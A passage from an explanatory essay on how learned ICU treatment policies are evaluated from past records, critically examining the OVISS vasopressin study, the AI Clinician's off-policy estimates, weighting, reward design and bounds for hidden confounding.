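The 140 patients with a weight of 10 supply 1,400 of the 2,000 weighted patients, so a few chance deaths among them could change the result. Analysts therefore often cap large weights, which is called truncation. A cap of 5 would make the estimate steadier, but estimated mortality would then be 20 per cent with both doses and 23 per cent with neither, a difference of 3 points when the true difference is 12.

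### From two steps to 120 hours

With hourly decisions, analysts usually combine the weights with pooled logistic regression. They give each patient one row of data for every hour, so a patient followed for 30 hours supplies 30 rows. The model is

log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) = αₜ + β × Cₜ,

where pₜ is the chance that a patient still alive at the start of hour t dies during it, αₜ lets that chance change over time, and Cₜ is 1 if the physician's action in that hour agreed with the policy and 0 if it did not. Raising e to the power β gives the odds ratio for agreement. Each row carries the patient's weight up to that hour, which is one over the product of the chances of all the choices so far.

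Because agreement can change from row to row, nobody has to survive to a certain hour before joining a group, which deals with immortal time bias. But the weights multiply from hour to hour and get large. If each of a physician's hourly choices had a 95 per cent chance, the weight after 48 hours would be about 12. If the physician then started a drug that only 2 per cent of similar patients start in that hour, the weight would be multiplied by 50. Analysts often multiply the weights by the average chance of each choice, which makes them less extreme but doesn't fix a lack of comparable patients.

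### The vasopressin study

The most prominent concordance analysis of this kind is the vasopressin study by Kalimouttou and colleagues (OVISS). It covered 14,453 adults with septic shock who were already on norepinephrine, in 232 American hospitals. The team trained its rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 628 more from the same hospitals and 10,217 from other hospitals. Each patient's record ran until they had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, left intensive care or reached hour 120.

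The rule recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of the 10,217 outside patients, while physicians gave it to 31 per cent. The rule also tended to start it earlier (a median of four hours after the onset of shock, compared with five for physicians), at a lower norepinephrine dose (0.20 compared with 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute) and at a lower SOFA score (7 compared with 9).

After weighting, agreement in a given hour was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41 per cent of the outside patients died, so the ratio would mean roughly five fewer deaths per 100 patients if it applied to the whole stay. Murray and colleagues consider this a larger effect than previous evidence suggests, since randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of 0.95, with an interval that includes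 no effect.

An outside test is more informative when prescribing habits differ, as they did here. Physicians at the University of Pittsburgh's hospitals started vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose was typically 0.6, compared with 0.14 in California.

The secondary results are odder, because agreement was associated with less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49) but was not associated with mechanical ventilation (1.00, 0.96 to 1.04). Vasopressin may help the kidneys by raising filtration pressure, as the team suggests, but earlier trials found little improvement in kidney function. The interval for kidney replacement is also too narrow. About 1,470 of the outside patients began kidney replacement after the onset of shock, and with that many events the interval should be no narrower than about 0.42 to 0.52. The calculation may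 have counted repeated hours from the same patients as independent observations.

### Which hours counted as agreement

The published counts show how rarely physicians followed the rule from start to finish. If they all refer to the 10,217 outside patients, they give this table:

| | Physicians started vasopressin | Physicians never started it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule recommended it | 2,362 | 6,522 | 8,884 |
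| Rule never recommended it | 824 | 509 | 1,333 |
| Total | 3,186 | 7,031 | 10,217 |

At most 847 patients (8 per cent) had the rule's treatment throughout, counting the 338 who got vasopressin in the recommended hour and the 509 for whom neither the rule nor the physicians started it. The table also shows that physicians gave vasopressin to 62 per cent (824) of the patients for whom the rule never recommended it, but to only 27 per cent of those for whom it did. Perhaps physicians started many of the 824 on the drug before the rule could have recommended it.

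The odds ratio of 0.81 therefore compares hours, most of them from patients whose treatment departed from the rule at some point. It doesn't estimate how many patients would die if a hospital adopted the rule.

Its meaning also depends on how the analysis classed the hours after a recommendation. The article counts an hour as concordant if the physician's action matched the recommended one, and the possible actions are to start vasopressin or not to start it. That definition fits at least two ways of counting. Take a ten-hour stay in which the rule says to start at hour four:

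| What must match in each hour | Physician starts at hour seven | Physician never starts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether vasopressin should be running | 7 of 10 hours agree | 3 of 10 hours agree |
| Whether vasopressin should start in that hour | 8 of 10 hours agree | 9 of 10 hours agree |

Under the second count, patients who never received the recommended drug score better, and 64 per cent of patients never received it. Agreement would then be weak evidence about vasopressin. Under the first count, agreement after the recommended hour means being on vasopressin. Physicians give it to sicker patients, so the unadjusted comparison would be biased against the rule, and an adjusted ratio of 0.81 would be more impressive.

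*OVISS*, Hrishee Vaidya's appraisal for the intensive care review site The Bottom Line, describes the analysis in yet another way, as a test of whether patients who received vasopressin did better when they got it at the recommended time. On that reading, most of the evidence for the rule's timing would come from the 338 patients.

The review also points out that where the rule and physicians seldom agree, the few patients whose treatment matches the rule get very large weights. The team truncated the weights, and Vaidya wants to know how many, since truncation brings back some of the bias. In the two-step example, capping the weights at 5 affected only 140 patients but removed most of the effect.

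### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

The weights can account only for severity that was recorded. Kalimouttou and colleagues had 14 hourly measurements, but no data on cultures or control of the infection's source. The Bottom Line notes that the data also lacked heart ultrasound, the speed at which blood returns to pressed skin, and changes within the hour, all of which can influence a decision to start vasopressin.

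To show how much this might matter, the team reported an E-value of 1.46. The E-value formula needs a risk ratio. When an outcome is common, an odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio, and a standard approximation is to take the square root. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, and because the formula is for ratios above 1, the next step is to invert it:

1 / 0.90 = 1.11

1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

Applying the same steps to 0.91, the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, gives about 1.27. A hidden cause of that strength would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

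Taking the square root of the odds ratio is a cautious choice. If the outcome in each row is death within that hour, which is rare, the odds ratio is already close to a ratio of hourly risks. The E-value would then be 1.77, or 1.43 for the end of the interval nearer 1.

Kalimouttou and colleagues take the figure to mean that, to explain the result, a confounder would have to increase both agreement with the rule and mortality by more than 45 per cent. This gets the direction wrong, because a confounder that increased both would make agreement look harmful. To create a false benefit, it must raise one and lower the other. For example, successful drainage of an abscess could explain the result if it were 1.46 times as common when physicians agreed with the rule and reduced the risk of death by about a third.

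Neither figure is large for intensive care. Murray and colleagues call the result moderately robust but warn that fairly small unrecorded differences could affect it. The formula also treats agreement as a single exposure, but an uncontrolled infection can influence a physician's choice every hour for days.

The team itself suggests one such cause: earlier vasopressin may reflect greater vigilance and closer monitoring, as in the well-staffed unit described earlier.

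### Two negative controls

A negative control is a comparison that should show no effect, so any effect is a sign of bias. The team used two. The first replaced the outcome with whether a death fell in an odd or even hour, and gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). The second replaced the exposure with agreement with a fixed rule of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began, and gave an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). The team reports no association in either.

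Both intervals are wide enough to include 1.23 (1/0.81), a distortion as large as the main result but in the direction that makes agreement look harmful. They exclude 0.81, which would count in the study's favour if the controls were exposed to the same biases as the main analysis.

The first control can't detect confounding by severity, which is the main concern. Very sick patients die more often than others, but their deaths are no more likely to fall at an odd hour. The test would therefore give a ratio near 1 even if severity explained the entire main result. It can still detect a mistake in how the analysis handles time.

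The second is more informative. It works better as a comparison policy than as a negative control, because vasopressin at two hours might help or harm. It is a fairly demanding comparison because, like the learned rule, it gives vasopressin early to most patients. Its interval doesn't overlap with the learned rule's, so the main result is not just what any early-vasopressin rule would produce.

Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, said that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions, but does show that outcomes are better with earlier vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses. Her first claim is sound, but the second is harder to defend because the simplest early rule, a fixed two-hour rule, showed no benefit. Either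 the learned rule identifies the right moment for each patient, or the patients whose physicians agreed with it had a better prognosis in some way that patients treated according to the two-hour rule did not.

### The simpler rules

The team also compared its model with three rules a physician could remember: start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or when mean arterial pressure is below 65 more than 12 hours after the onset of shock. Agreement with each rule was associated with significantly higher odds of death than the physicians' actual choices were.

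Waiting that long may do harm, but a patient who starts vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7 is also very ill. The weights account for dose and lactate, yet patients above a threshold still differ a great deal, and those who got vasopressin may have been the ones whose pressure was falling fastest. However, hours below the threshold in which physicians gave no vasopressin also agree with these rules, and they come from healthier patients. Which group dominates again depends on how the analysis classified the hours, so selection of sicker patients is a plausible but unproven explanation for the poor results.

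Murray and colleagues object that the rules are not clinically relevant, because current guidelines and evidence favour starting earlier. They suggest thresholds of 2 mmol/L for lactate, 0.25 for norepinephrine or six hours from onset. The norepinephrine threshold would be a particularly good test, because the learned rule's median was 0.20. If a single threshold did as well as the model, hospitals would have little reason to use the model. If agreement with that threshold were also associated with lower mortality, the same question of confounding would remain.

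### Results that changed with the settings

The association with mortality depended on how the team trained the rule. One training setting is the discount factor, which determines how much a future reward is worth now. The main analysis used 0.99 per hour, so a death 24 hours away counts for 79 per cent of its full value (0.99²⁴). At 0.95 it counts for 29 per cent, and the odds ratio for the resulting rule was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11), which was no longer significant.

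This doesn't count heavily against the study, because a policy trained to look less far ahead is a different policy and may be worse. Murray and colleagues argue that even 0.90, the lowest discount factor the team tried, puts heavy emphasis on the long term, and they propose testing 0.5 to 0.7. But with hourly steps, a reward loses half its value in under seven hours at 0.90, and in one to two hours at the values they propose, which is too short for a policy meant to prevent deaths days later.

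The result also lost significance when the team used two-hour steps. This is harder to explain, because the patients and the drug are the same and the rule would seldom need to change its advice by more than an hour. Wider steps could make the timing less exact and the estimate less precise. They would also change which hours count as agreement.

The third change was to the reward. The Bottom Line lists its parts:

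| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower lactate within six hours | +1 |
| Mean arterial pressure back to 65 or more within four hours | +1 |
| Lower SOFA score within six hours | +3 |
| Lower norepinephrine dose within four hours | +1 |

When the team gave the components equal weight, the association was no longer significant. In a review, Vaidya calls the values arbitrary and gives the example of two patients who both score 24 points for survival. One leaves intensive care for an ordinary ward after 24 hours, and the other dies after 44 hours (44 − 20).

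The reward may also favour vasopressin because it counts some of the drug's effects more than once. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets physicians reduce norepinephrine, and each of these adds a point to the reward. The original SOFA score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, so cutting norepinephrine from 0.15 to 0.05 after vasopressin starts also lowers the SOFA score by one, which adds three more points to the reward. Because each hour's reward covers the next six hours, one lasting fall in the score can be rewarded in up to six successive hours, for a total of 18 points, almost as much as the penalty for death. Vaidya criticises this double-counting, and Murray and colleagues warn that small repeated rewards could outweigh mortality. The double-counting may partly explain why the rule recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of patients.

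None of this shows that the rule is wrong, because the mortality analysis uses actual deaths, not the reward. But the reported benefit depends on settings that were chosen, and a reader can't tell how many other reasonable combinations would have given an odds ratio clearly below 1.

The result was similar when the team looked only at patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and whose physicians gave it, a comparison that concerns only when the drug was started. The association disappeared among patients for whom the rule never recommended vasopressin, and among those whose physicians had started it within 12 hours. The study therefore offers no evidence that physicians should follow the rule when it advises against the drug. After the team adjusted for characteristics of the hospital and the unit, the odds ratio at the Pittsburgh hospitals was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). The team called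 this consistent with the main result, and the estimate is similar, but the interval now includes 1, which means no effect.

### The records and the authors' own reservations

Some of the data look incomplete. The article reports that 75 per cent of the Pittsburgh patients were on a mechanical ventilator during the study period, but only 14 per cent in the national database and 7 per cent in Boston, where 38 per cent of patients died. Differences in practice are unlikely to be that large. The model uses ventilation as one of its signs of severity, so if the Boston records miss most of it, they also understate how sick those patients were. Murray and colleagues doubt that researchers can reliably identify septic shock in either the national or the Boston database using the study's definition.

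The article also gives the outside patients a median SOFA score of 6 at the onset of shock, but the medians for the three groups are 4, 4 and 5, so the combined median cannot be 6. Lesnick's *AI says (A)Initiate vasopressin … now!* cites an erratum that JAMA published on 6 May 2025, two weeks before the article's print issue. The headline result seems unchanged, since the Bottom Line review of 19 May and Murray and colleagues' 2026 paper both give 0.81, but the detailed figures are worth checking against the correction before reuse.

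Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge many of their study's limits. They did not test the rule on patients prospectively, and say that bedside use would require randomised trials. They had no data from low- or middle-income countries and no long-term outcomes for survivors. They filled gaps in the data by carrying the last measurement forward, and did not vary the time lag between measurements and decisions when adjusting for confounding. The rule covers only when to start vasopressin, not how much to give or when to stop. They add that confounding may have obscured the true effects.

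Vaidya still broadly favours testing such a system at the bedside, with a physician checking that its decisions are safe, but would first update the model with newer methods. One reason is that the training algorithm could recommend, without penalty, actions that physicians had never taken in a given state. Another obstacle is that the data are not available, according to the article's data-sharing statement.

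### Ventilator settings

A more recent study used weighting for a different outcome. Lee and colleagues published VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. They trained it on past records and intensive care specialists' preferences. Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, discusses it in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026).

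The study included 4,296 adults and used data from 3,002 of them to develop the system. In a weighted comparison, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days among 283 patients at Seoul National University Hospital, and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Bihorac notes that the larger difference comes from the smaller group. That group was also the internal one, where a policy usually performs best.

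Researchers usually count ventilator-free days over 28 days and assign zero to patients who die. A difference of five days could mean that every patient came off the ventilator five days sooner, or that 20 more patients in every 100 survived with 25 ventilator-free days each. Either would be a remarkable benefit from better ventilator settings alone.

Bihorac offers a simpler possibility, that physicians agree with the algorithm more often when a patient's course is easier to manage. Training the algorithm on specialists' preferences could strengthen this effect, because specialists probably agree most about routine patients, who come off the ventilator soonest. A physician may also choose a ventilator setting because of a change in the patient that the records capture poorly.

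Lee and colleagues also used a separate method, fitted Q-evaluation, which estimated a higher value for VentPilot than for physicians. Bihorac points out that this estimate is in units of the study's own reward and is not the source of the 5.0 days. The VentPilot team acknowledges the limits of using past records and calls for clinical evaluation of the system's safety, usability and impact.

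## Off-policy evaluation as a weighted form of concordance

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would fare under one policy from the records of patients treated under another. It has a firmer statistical basis than a dose-gap curve, and the AI Clinician study used it for its main result. But the most common method, importance sampling, also relies on the patients whose treatment agreed with the policy and gives the rest little or no weight.

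### A three-step case

Importance sampling asks how much likelier a patient's recorded treatments would have been under the new policy than under the physicians. Write π(a|s) for the chance that the new policy gives treatment a in state s, and μ(a|s) for the chance that physicians give it. The weight of a stay with T steps is

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / μ(a_T|s_T)].

The estimate is the average of w × R over all patients, where R is the patient's total reward. To estimate mortality, R is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who lived.

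Most learned policies recommend a single treatment in each state, so π is 1 for that treatment and 0 for any other. Suppose physicians had a 50, 40 and 20 per cent chance of giving the recommended treatment at three successive steps. A patient who received it at all three steps has a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2) = 25, the same as in inverse probability weighting. A patient who received it at the first two steps but not the third has a weight of zero.

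Suppose each of the 1,000 patients in the first hypothetical hospital now has a stay of three steps. As before, 10 per cent of the mild patients and 40 per cent of the severe ones die, whatever the dose.

| Patients | Chance of agreement at all three steps | Matched throughout | Deaths among them | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mild | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 500 | 50 |
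| 500 severe | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 20 | 8 | 25 | 500 | 200 |

A plain concordance analysis would give a death rate of 15 per cent, since 18 of the 120 fully matching patients died. Importance sampling uses the same 120 patients and gets the correct rate, 250 in 1,000 or 25 per cent, because the weights restore the severe patients to their proper proportion. The other 880 patients affect the result only by helping to estimate the physicians' probabilities.

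*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses off-policy evaluation to estimate the value of an AI system's advice on 6,928 held-out patients. It describes the technique as giving more weight to periods in which the physician's decision was consistent with the AI's recommendation, and less to others.

The correction is fragile because half of the weighted patients are copies of 20 real ones. If two fewer of those 20 had died, estimated mortality would be 20 per cent. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Here it is 67, so the estimate is about as noisy as one from 67 equally weighted patients.

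Chance also affects the total weight. If 25 severe patients had matched and 10 had died, the weights would add up to 1,125, and the estimate would rise to 30 per cent. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which gives 27 per cent. This estimate is steadier and can't exceed 100 per cent mortality, but it is biased in small samples. If only one patient matches, for example, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

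### Who was left in the sepsis records

Only 25 of the 3,855 patients studied by Gottesman and colleagues had treatment that fully matched the learned policy, and their stays were short. No other patients had any weight in the estimate for that policy. Even for a policy of always choosing the physicians' most common action, only 167 patients, or 4 per cent, had any weight.

The team compared several estimators across 50 different splits of the data into training and test sets. Survival was worth +100 points and death −100, so every policy's true value had to lie in that range, yet ordinary importance sampling gave estimates many orders of magnitude outside it. A "per-decision" version, which weights each reward only by the choices made before it, can help when rewards arrive throughout a stay, but it had no advantage here because the only reward came at the end, after every choice.

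The weighted versions gave believable values but could not clearly separate the policies. One weighted version ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the physicians' own. Its estimate for that policy used only patients who received neither treatment, and those patients were at lower risk.

In principle the weights should correct for this, since a severely ill patient who went untreated would count many times over. But the correction fails if the data contain no such patients. Suppose physicians treat all 500 severe patients in the example and leave some mild ones untreated. The weights of the untreated patients then add up to about 500, and dividing by that sum gives a mortality of 10 per cent, which reflects only the mild patients. The problem is visible before the division, because the weights should average about 1 per patient in the whole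 data set and here they average 0.5.

Long stays reduce the effective sample size, but it can be small for short stays too. Rhee's stroke policies involved only two decisions and six treatments, yet the effective sample size was 0.21 per cent of the data. One reason is that physicians gave the most common treatment 35 times as often as the rarest. Rhee therefore ruled out importance sampling.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the distribution of the weights. They also suggest evaluating policies that offer several treatments with different probabilities, so that more patients keep a nonzero weight. Physicians might also prefer such a policy because it leaves them a choice.

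### What a score of 84.5 would mean

The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling and softened their policy in this way, giving the recommended action a probability of 99 per cent and the other actions a combined 1 per cent. Every patient then has some weight. But if 24 other actions share the 1 per cent equally, a departure from the recommendation multiplies the numerator of that weight by about 0.0004 instead of 0.99, which makes the weight about 2,400 times smaller if the physicians' probabilities are the same for both actions. The estimate therefore still comes mostly from the patients whose treatment most closely matched the policy.

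In the Philips data, the policy's median estimated value was 84.5 (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7), against 56.9 (54.7 to 58.8) for the clinicians. The scale again ran from −100 to +100. To turn such a score into a death rate, Gottesman and colleagues use the approximation

value ≈ γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m),

where m is mortality, T is the length of stay in steps and γ is the discount factor. Hospital mortality was 16.4 per cent, which would give 67 points without discounting. The clinicians' 56.9 therefore implies that discounting took off about 15 per cent. With the same discounting, a policy under which nobody died would score about 85.

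Taken literally, the estimate implies that the policy would prevent almost every in-hospital death from sepsis. A less extreme reading is that the heavily weighted patients had short stays, so discounting reduced their returns less. Even with no discounting, an estimate of 84.5 would correspond to a mortality of about 8 per cent, less than half the actual rate, and would depend on unusually short stays like those in Gottesman's matching group. The article does not report an effective sample size, which would help to show which reading is right.

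### The best of 500

The 500 versions of the policy came from different random divisions and groupings of the Boston data. The developers estimated each version's value on the patients left out of its training and kept the version with the highest 95 per cent lower confidence bound.

Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates favours those that are too high by chance. If 500 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would on average be about three standard deviations too high, or about 30 points if the standard deviation were 10 points.

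Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound is more cautious, since it penalises uncertain estimates, but it can still overestimate the chosen policy's value. A one-sided 95 per cent lower bound lies above the true value 5 per cent of the time, so about 25 of 500 equally good policies would have bounds that were too high, and the chosen policy would be one of them. The AI Clinician's 500 estimates drew on overlapping patients, so their errors were not independent and the overestimate was probably smaller.

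A worse problem is that the bounds came from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the same patients to measure how much the estimate varies. If a policy's few heavily weighted patients all happened to survive, nearly every resample will give a high value. Having so little evidence about the policy then produces a narrow interval and a high lower bound.

The study reports that once the team had built enough models, the best policy's lower bound consistently exceeded the upper bound of the highest-valued clinicians' policy. But adding models can only raise the best lower bound. It can only raise the clinicians' highest bound too, though probably by less, because estimates of the value of treatment that patients actually received are much less noisy.

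Testing the winning policy on the Philips patients guarded against luck in the Boston sample, but not against selection by severity if physicians in both places treated sick patients in similar ways. The developers also kept the policy fixed and re-estimated the clinicians' behaviour from 500 different groupings of the patients. The policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4 per cent of these groupings, so in about a third of them, regrouping the same patients was enough to remove the clear advantage.

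### The zero-drug dispute

The AI Clinician article also shows estimated values for a policy that never gives either drug. In most of the 500 runs, this policy scored higher than the clinicians, a result that Jeter and colleagues said "does not pass the smell test." They attributed it to the estimator. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the clinicians. If the learned policy would have treated that patient differently, the estimator gives the patient almost no weight, so the death hardly counts against the policy. A policy could therefore score well by differing from physicians in the hard cases.

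Komorowski and colleagues agreed that weighted importance sampling evaluates the zero-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, because it discards everyone who received a drug. But they denied that this affected their own policy, which recommended more vasopressor than physicians gave. They argued that if a bias towards healthy, untreated patients were prominent, the AI Clinician would mostly have recommended no treatment. They added that the clinicians' policy resembled the zero-drug policy more than theirs did, yet had the lowest value of the three.

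Neither point answers the objection, because the estimate depends on which patients still have weight after the comparison. A policy can lose its severe patients as easily by recommending too much as too little. Suppose a policy gives no drug to the 500 mild patients in the example and high doses to the 500 severe ones. Physicians sometimes give a severe patient the recommended high dose, but no severe patient receives it at all three steps. Only mild patients match throughout, so estimated mortality is 10 per cent, the same as for the zero-drug policy. The clinicians' low value also fits Jeter's explanation. Estimating it needs no matching, so it includes the patients who drop out of the other two estimates.

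According to the reply, physicians chose the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 states, but that figure describes single steps, and the weights depend on whole stays. Stays in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps. If physicians made the recommended choice half of the time, independently at each step, about one 14-step stay in 16,000 would match throughout, or roughly five of the 79,073 test admissions. In practice, agreement clusters in stable patients, so there were probably more full matches than that, and in healthier patients.

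Jeter and colleagues overstate their case. They describe importance sampling as part of the policy's training, but the developers trained each policy on a separate model of how patients move between states. The estimator influenced only which of the 500 policies was chosen. Jeter and colleagues also treat the loss of hard cases as inevitable, but the weights restore severe patients when enough of them match, as in the first table.

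Their own reconstruction left out untreated patients, and its results suggest that this exclusion does not solve the problem. In that group 40 per cent died, which corresponds to a value of roughly 15 to 20. The best learned policy had a value of 40, equivalent to about 30 per cent mortality. The same method therefore estimated a large gain for a policy that they considered unsafe. Neither side published a table showing the number, severity and length of stay of the heavily weighted patients, which could have narrowed the dispute.

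### Adding a model of the outcome

Doubly robust estimators start from a model's prediction for every patient and use the weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, give the estimate for one patient as

V̂(s) + [π(a|s) / μ(a|s)] × (r − R̂(s, a)),

where r is the actual outcome, R̂ is the model's prediction for the treatment given, and V̂ is its prediction under the policy.

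In the three-step example, a poor model might predict 20 per cent mortality for everyone. It predicts 20 deaths among the 100 mild matching patients, but there are 10, and a weight of 5 turns the error of −10 into −50. It predicts 4 deaths among the 20 severe matching patients, but there are 8, and a weight of 25 turns the error of +4 into +100. The net correction is 50 deaths per 1,000 patients, which raises the estimate from 20 per cent to the correct 25 per cent. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the model or the physicians' probabilities are right. A good model also makes smaller errors, so large weights distort the estimate less.

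When few patients match, however, the model's errors go largely uncorrected. In Gottesman's test, the model alone gave the learned policy an estimated value of about 70, which by the team's approximation would require no deaths and stays about half as long as usual. The learned policy scored higher than the physicians under the weighted doubly robust estimator, but this possible advantage disappeared under the comparable estimator that used no model.

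Fitted Q-evaluation uses no weights and works backwards from the end of the stay. At the last step, a regression predicts the outcome from the patient's state and treatment. At the step before, another regression predicts the value of the next state, assuming that the patient will then get the recommended treatment, and so on back to the start. This method uses every patient's record, even if their treatment never matched the recommendation. But where physicians rarely gave the recommended treatment, the regression has to extrapolate from patients who got something else.

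*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support* (2026) shows how much such gaps can matter. It examines ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment built from the Boston records, in which researchers can calculate any policy's value exactly. The environment needs a rule for treatments that the records can't support in a given state. If the rule gives such a treatment the average effect of the supported ones, a random policy scores 0.780 and the clinicians' policy 0.782. If the rule ends the episode instead, the scores fall to 0.008 and 0.416. Researchers can't tell from the records which rule is closer to the truth.

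*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports both a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q-evaluation for its 571 patients because the two approaches fail for different reasons, and it treats agreement between them as more informative than either alone. Using both is sensible because the choice of method matters. In more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, Luo and colleagues found that random policies sometimes beat learned ones, depending on the reward and the evaluation method.

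Fitted Q-evaluation is at least better than reading a policy's value directly from the Q-function that produced it. Learning algorithms pick the treatment with the highest Q-value, so they favour treatments whose Q-values are overestimated. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that the direct reading gave values 5 to 131 times as high as fitted Q-evaluation did.

Yet fitted Q-evaluation also produced Rhee's one-year result, which disappeared after adjustment for patients' initial condition, and the three-month results followed the same pattern. The policy's advantage over physicians was 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when the reward included a penalty for early deterioration, and 0.0025 (p = 0.29) after the adjustment. The 0.0101 advantage had an E-value of 18.37, but Rhee calculated it from a risk ratio obtained by raising e to the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. The E-value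 therefore mostly reflects the estimate's precision and is a poor guide to how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away the advantage.

### Why hidden causes survive every method

All these estimators use the same charts, so they can agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier example of patients with identical charts, mortality was 16 per cent among the 500 untreated patients but would be 25 per cent if nobody were treated. Importance sampling gives each untreated patient a weight of 2 and estimates 16 per cent. A regression on the chart also predicts 16 per cent. The doubly robust estimate is the same, because the regression's prediction matches the mortality observed among untreated patients and so the correction is zero.

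Intensive care records have gaps of this kind. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that physicians often stop vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care, not because blood pressure has recovered, and that the data contain no label for the goal of care. In these cases, stopping the drug precedes death but does not cause it. The AI Clinician study used a rule to exclude such patients, but the rule was only a guess at who they were.

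Repeated decisions magnify the bias. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a treatment that has no effect. Suppose half of all patients have a hidden sign of good prognosis and survive, while the other half die. At each step the sign doubles the odds of treatment, so physicians treat about 59 per cent of patients who have it and 41 per cent of the rest. Always treating would leave survival at 50 per cent. But among patients treated at every step, survival is 59 per cent with one step, 80 per cent with four and 99 per cent with 13.

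### Bounds on the damage

Researchers can't detect a hidden cause from the records, but they can assume a limit on its strength and calculate the best and worst values that the data allow. In the example with identical charts, physicians withheld the drug from half of the patients. Suppose hidden signs could have doubled or halved the odds of that decision for any patient. The true chance of going untreated then lies between one third and two thirds, and the correct weight between 1.5 and 3. If all 80 untreated patients who died have a weight of 3 and the 420 survivors a weight of 1.5, mortality is 28 per cent. Reversing the weights gives 9 per cent. Because this range includes 25 per cent, the apparent improvement from 25 to 16 per cent is no longer certain.

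This simple bound widens quickly with each added decision. With three such decisions in a row, and the same 16 per cent mortality among patients who matched at all three, it would range from 2 to 60 per cent.

Namkoong and colleagues get narrower bounds by assuming that a hidden cause affects only one decision. They tested their method in a sepsis simulator, comparing policies that gave or withheld antibiotics at the start. An unrecorded illness influenced the physicians' first choice, changing the odds of antibiotics by a factor of 5. Their bounds favoured giving antibiotics up to an assumed factor of 5.6, whereas the simple bound stopped doing so at 1.75. The assumption is plausible for the first antibiotic, but less so for vasopressors, which physicians adjust throughout a stay in response to what they see. They also found that estimation became difficult beyond ten steps because too few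 patients' treatments matched the policy being evaluated.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, allow for hidden causes at every step and apply their method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III. To judge how strong a hidden cause could plausibly be, they dropped each recorded variable in turn and measured how much the odds of treatment changed. The odds changed by a factor of at most 1.42 in 90 per cent of cases and 2.48 in 99 per cent. A hidden cause about as influential as the recorded variables could therefore have roughly the strength assumed in the example above.

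They then looked for the policy with the best worst-case value. With no hidden confounding allowed, it recommended an even mix of treatments. As they allowed for stronger confounding, it recommended no treatment or fluids alone for fewer patients, and vasopressors for more. The records alone give weak support to recommendations that change this much under a moderate allowance for hidden confounding.

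The method itself assumes that hidden causes persist from one step to the next only through the recorded state. An undrained abscess or a decision for comfort care can last for days without being recorded there. Bruns-Smith and Zhou add earlier measurements to the state to reduce this problem, and advise collecting better data if lasting hidden causes are the main concern. In a small simulation that violated this assumption, the ordinary method chose an aggressive treatment that lost 2.34 points and the cautious version still lost between 1.57 and 2.01, while always choosing the moderate treatment would have lost nothing.

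## Target trial emulation and differences between hospitals

Analysts use weights and bounds to correct a comparison they have already chosen, but two study designs change the comparison itself. Target trial emulation arranges patients' records as if they came from a randomised trial, with the same starting point for everyone. The other design compares hospitals instead of patients, because a hospital's usual practice shouldn't depend on how sick any one patient is.

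### Writing down the trial

Researchers who emulate a target trial first describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, then imitate each part of it in the records. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists what the description must cover, including the eligibility criteria, the treatment strategies compared, the start of follow-up and the outcome. Eligibility, assignment to a strategy and the start of follow-up should coincide, as they do when a trial randomises a patient. The guide cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, over 75 per cent of which had at least one avoidable bias because these three did not coincide.

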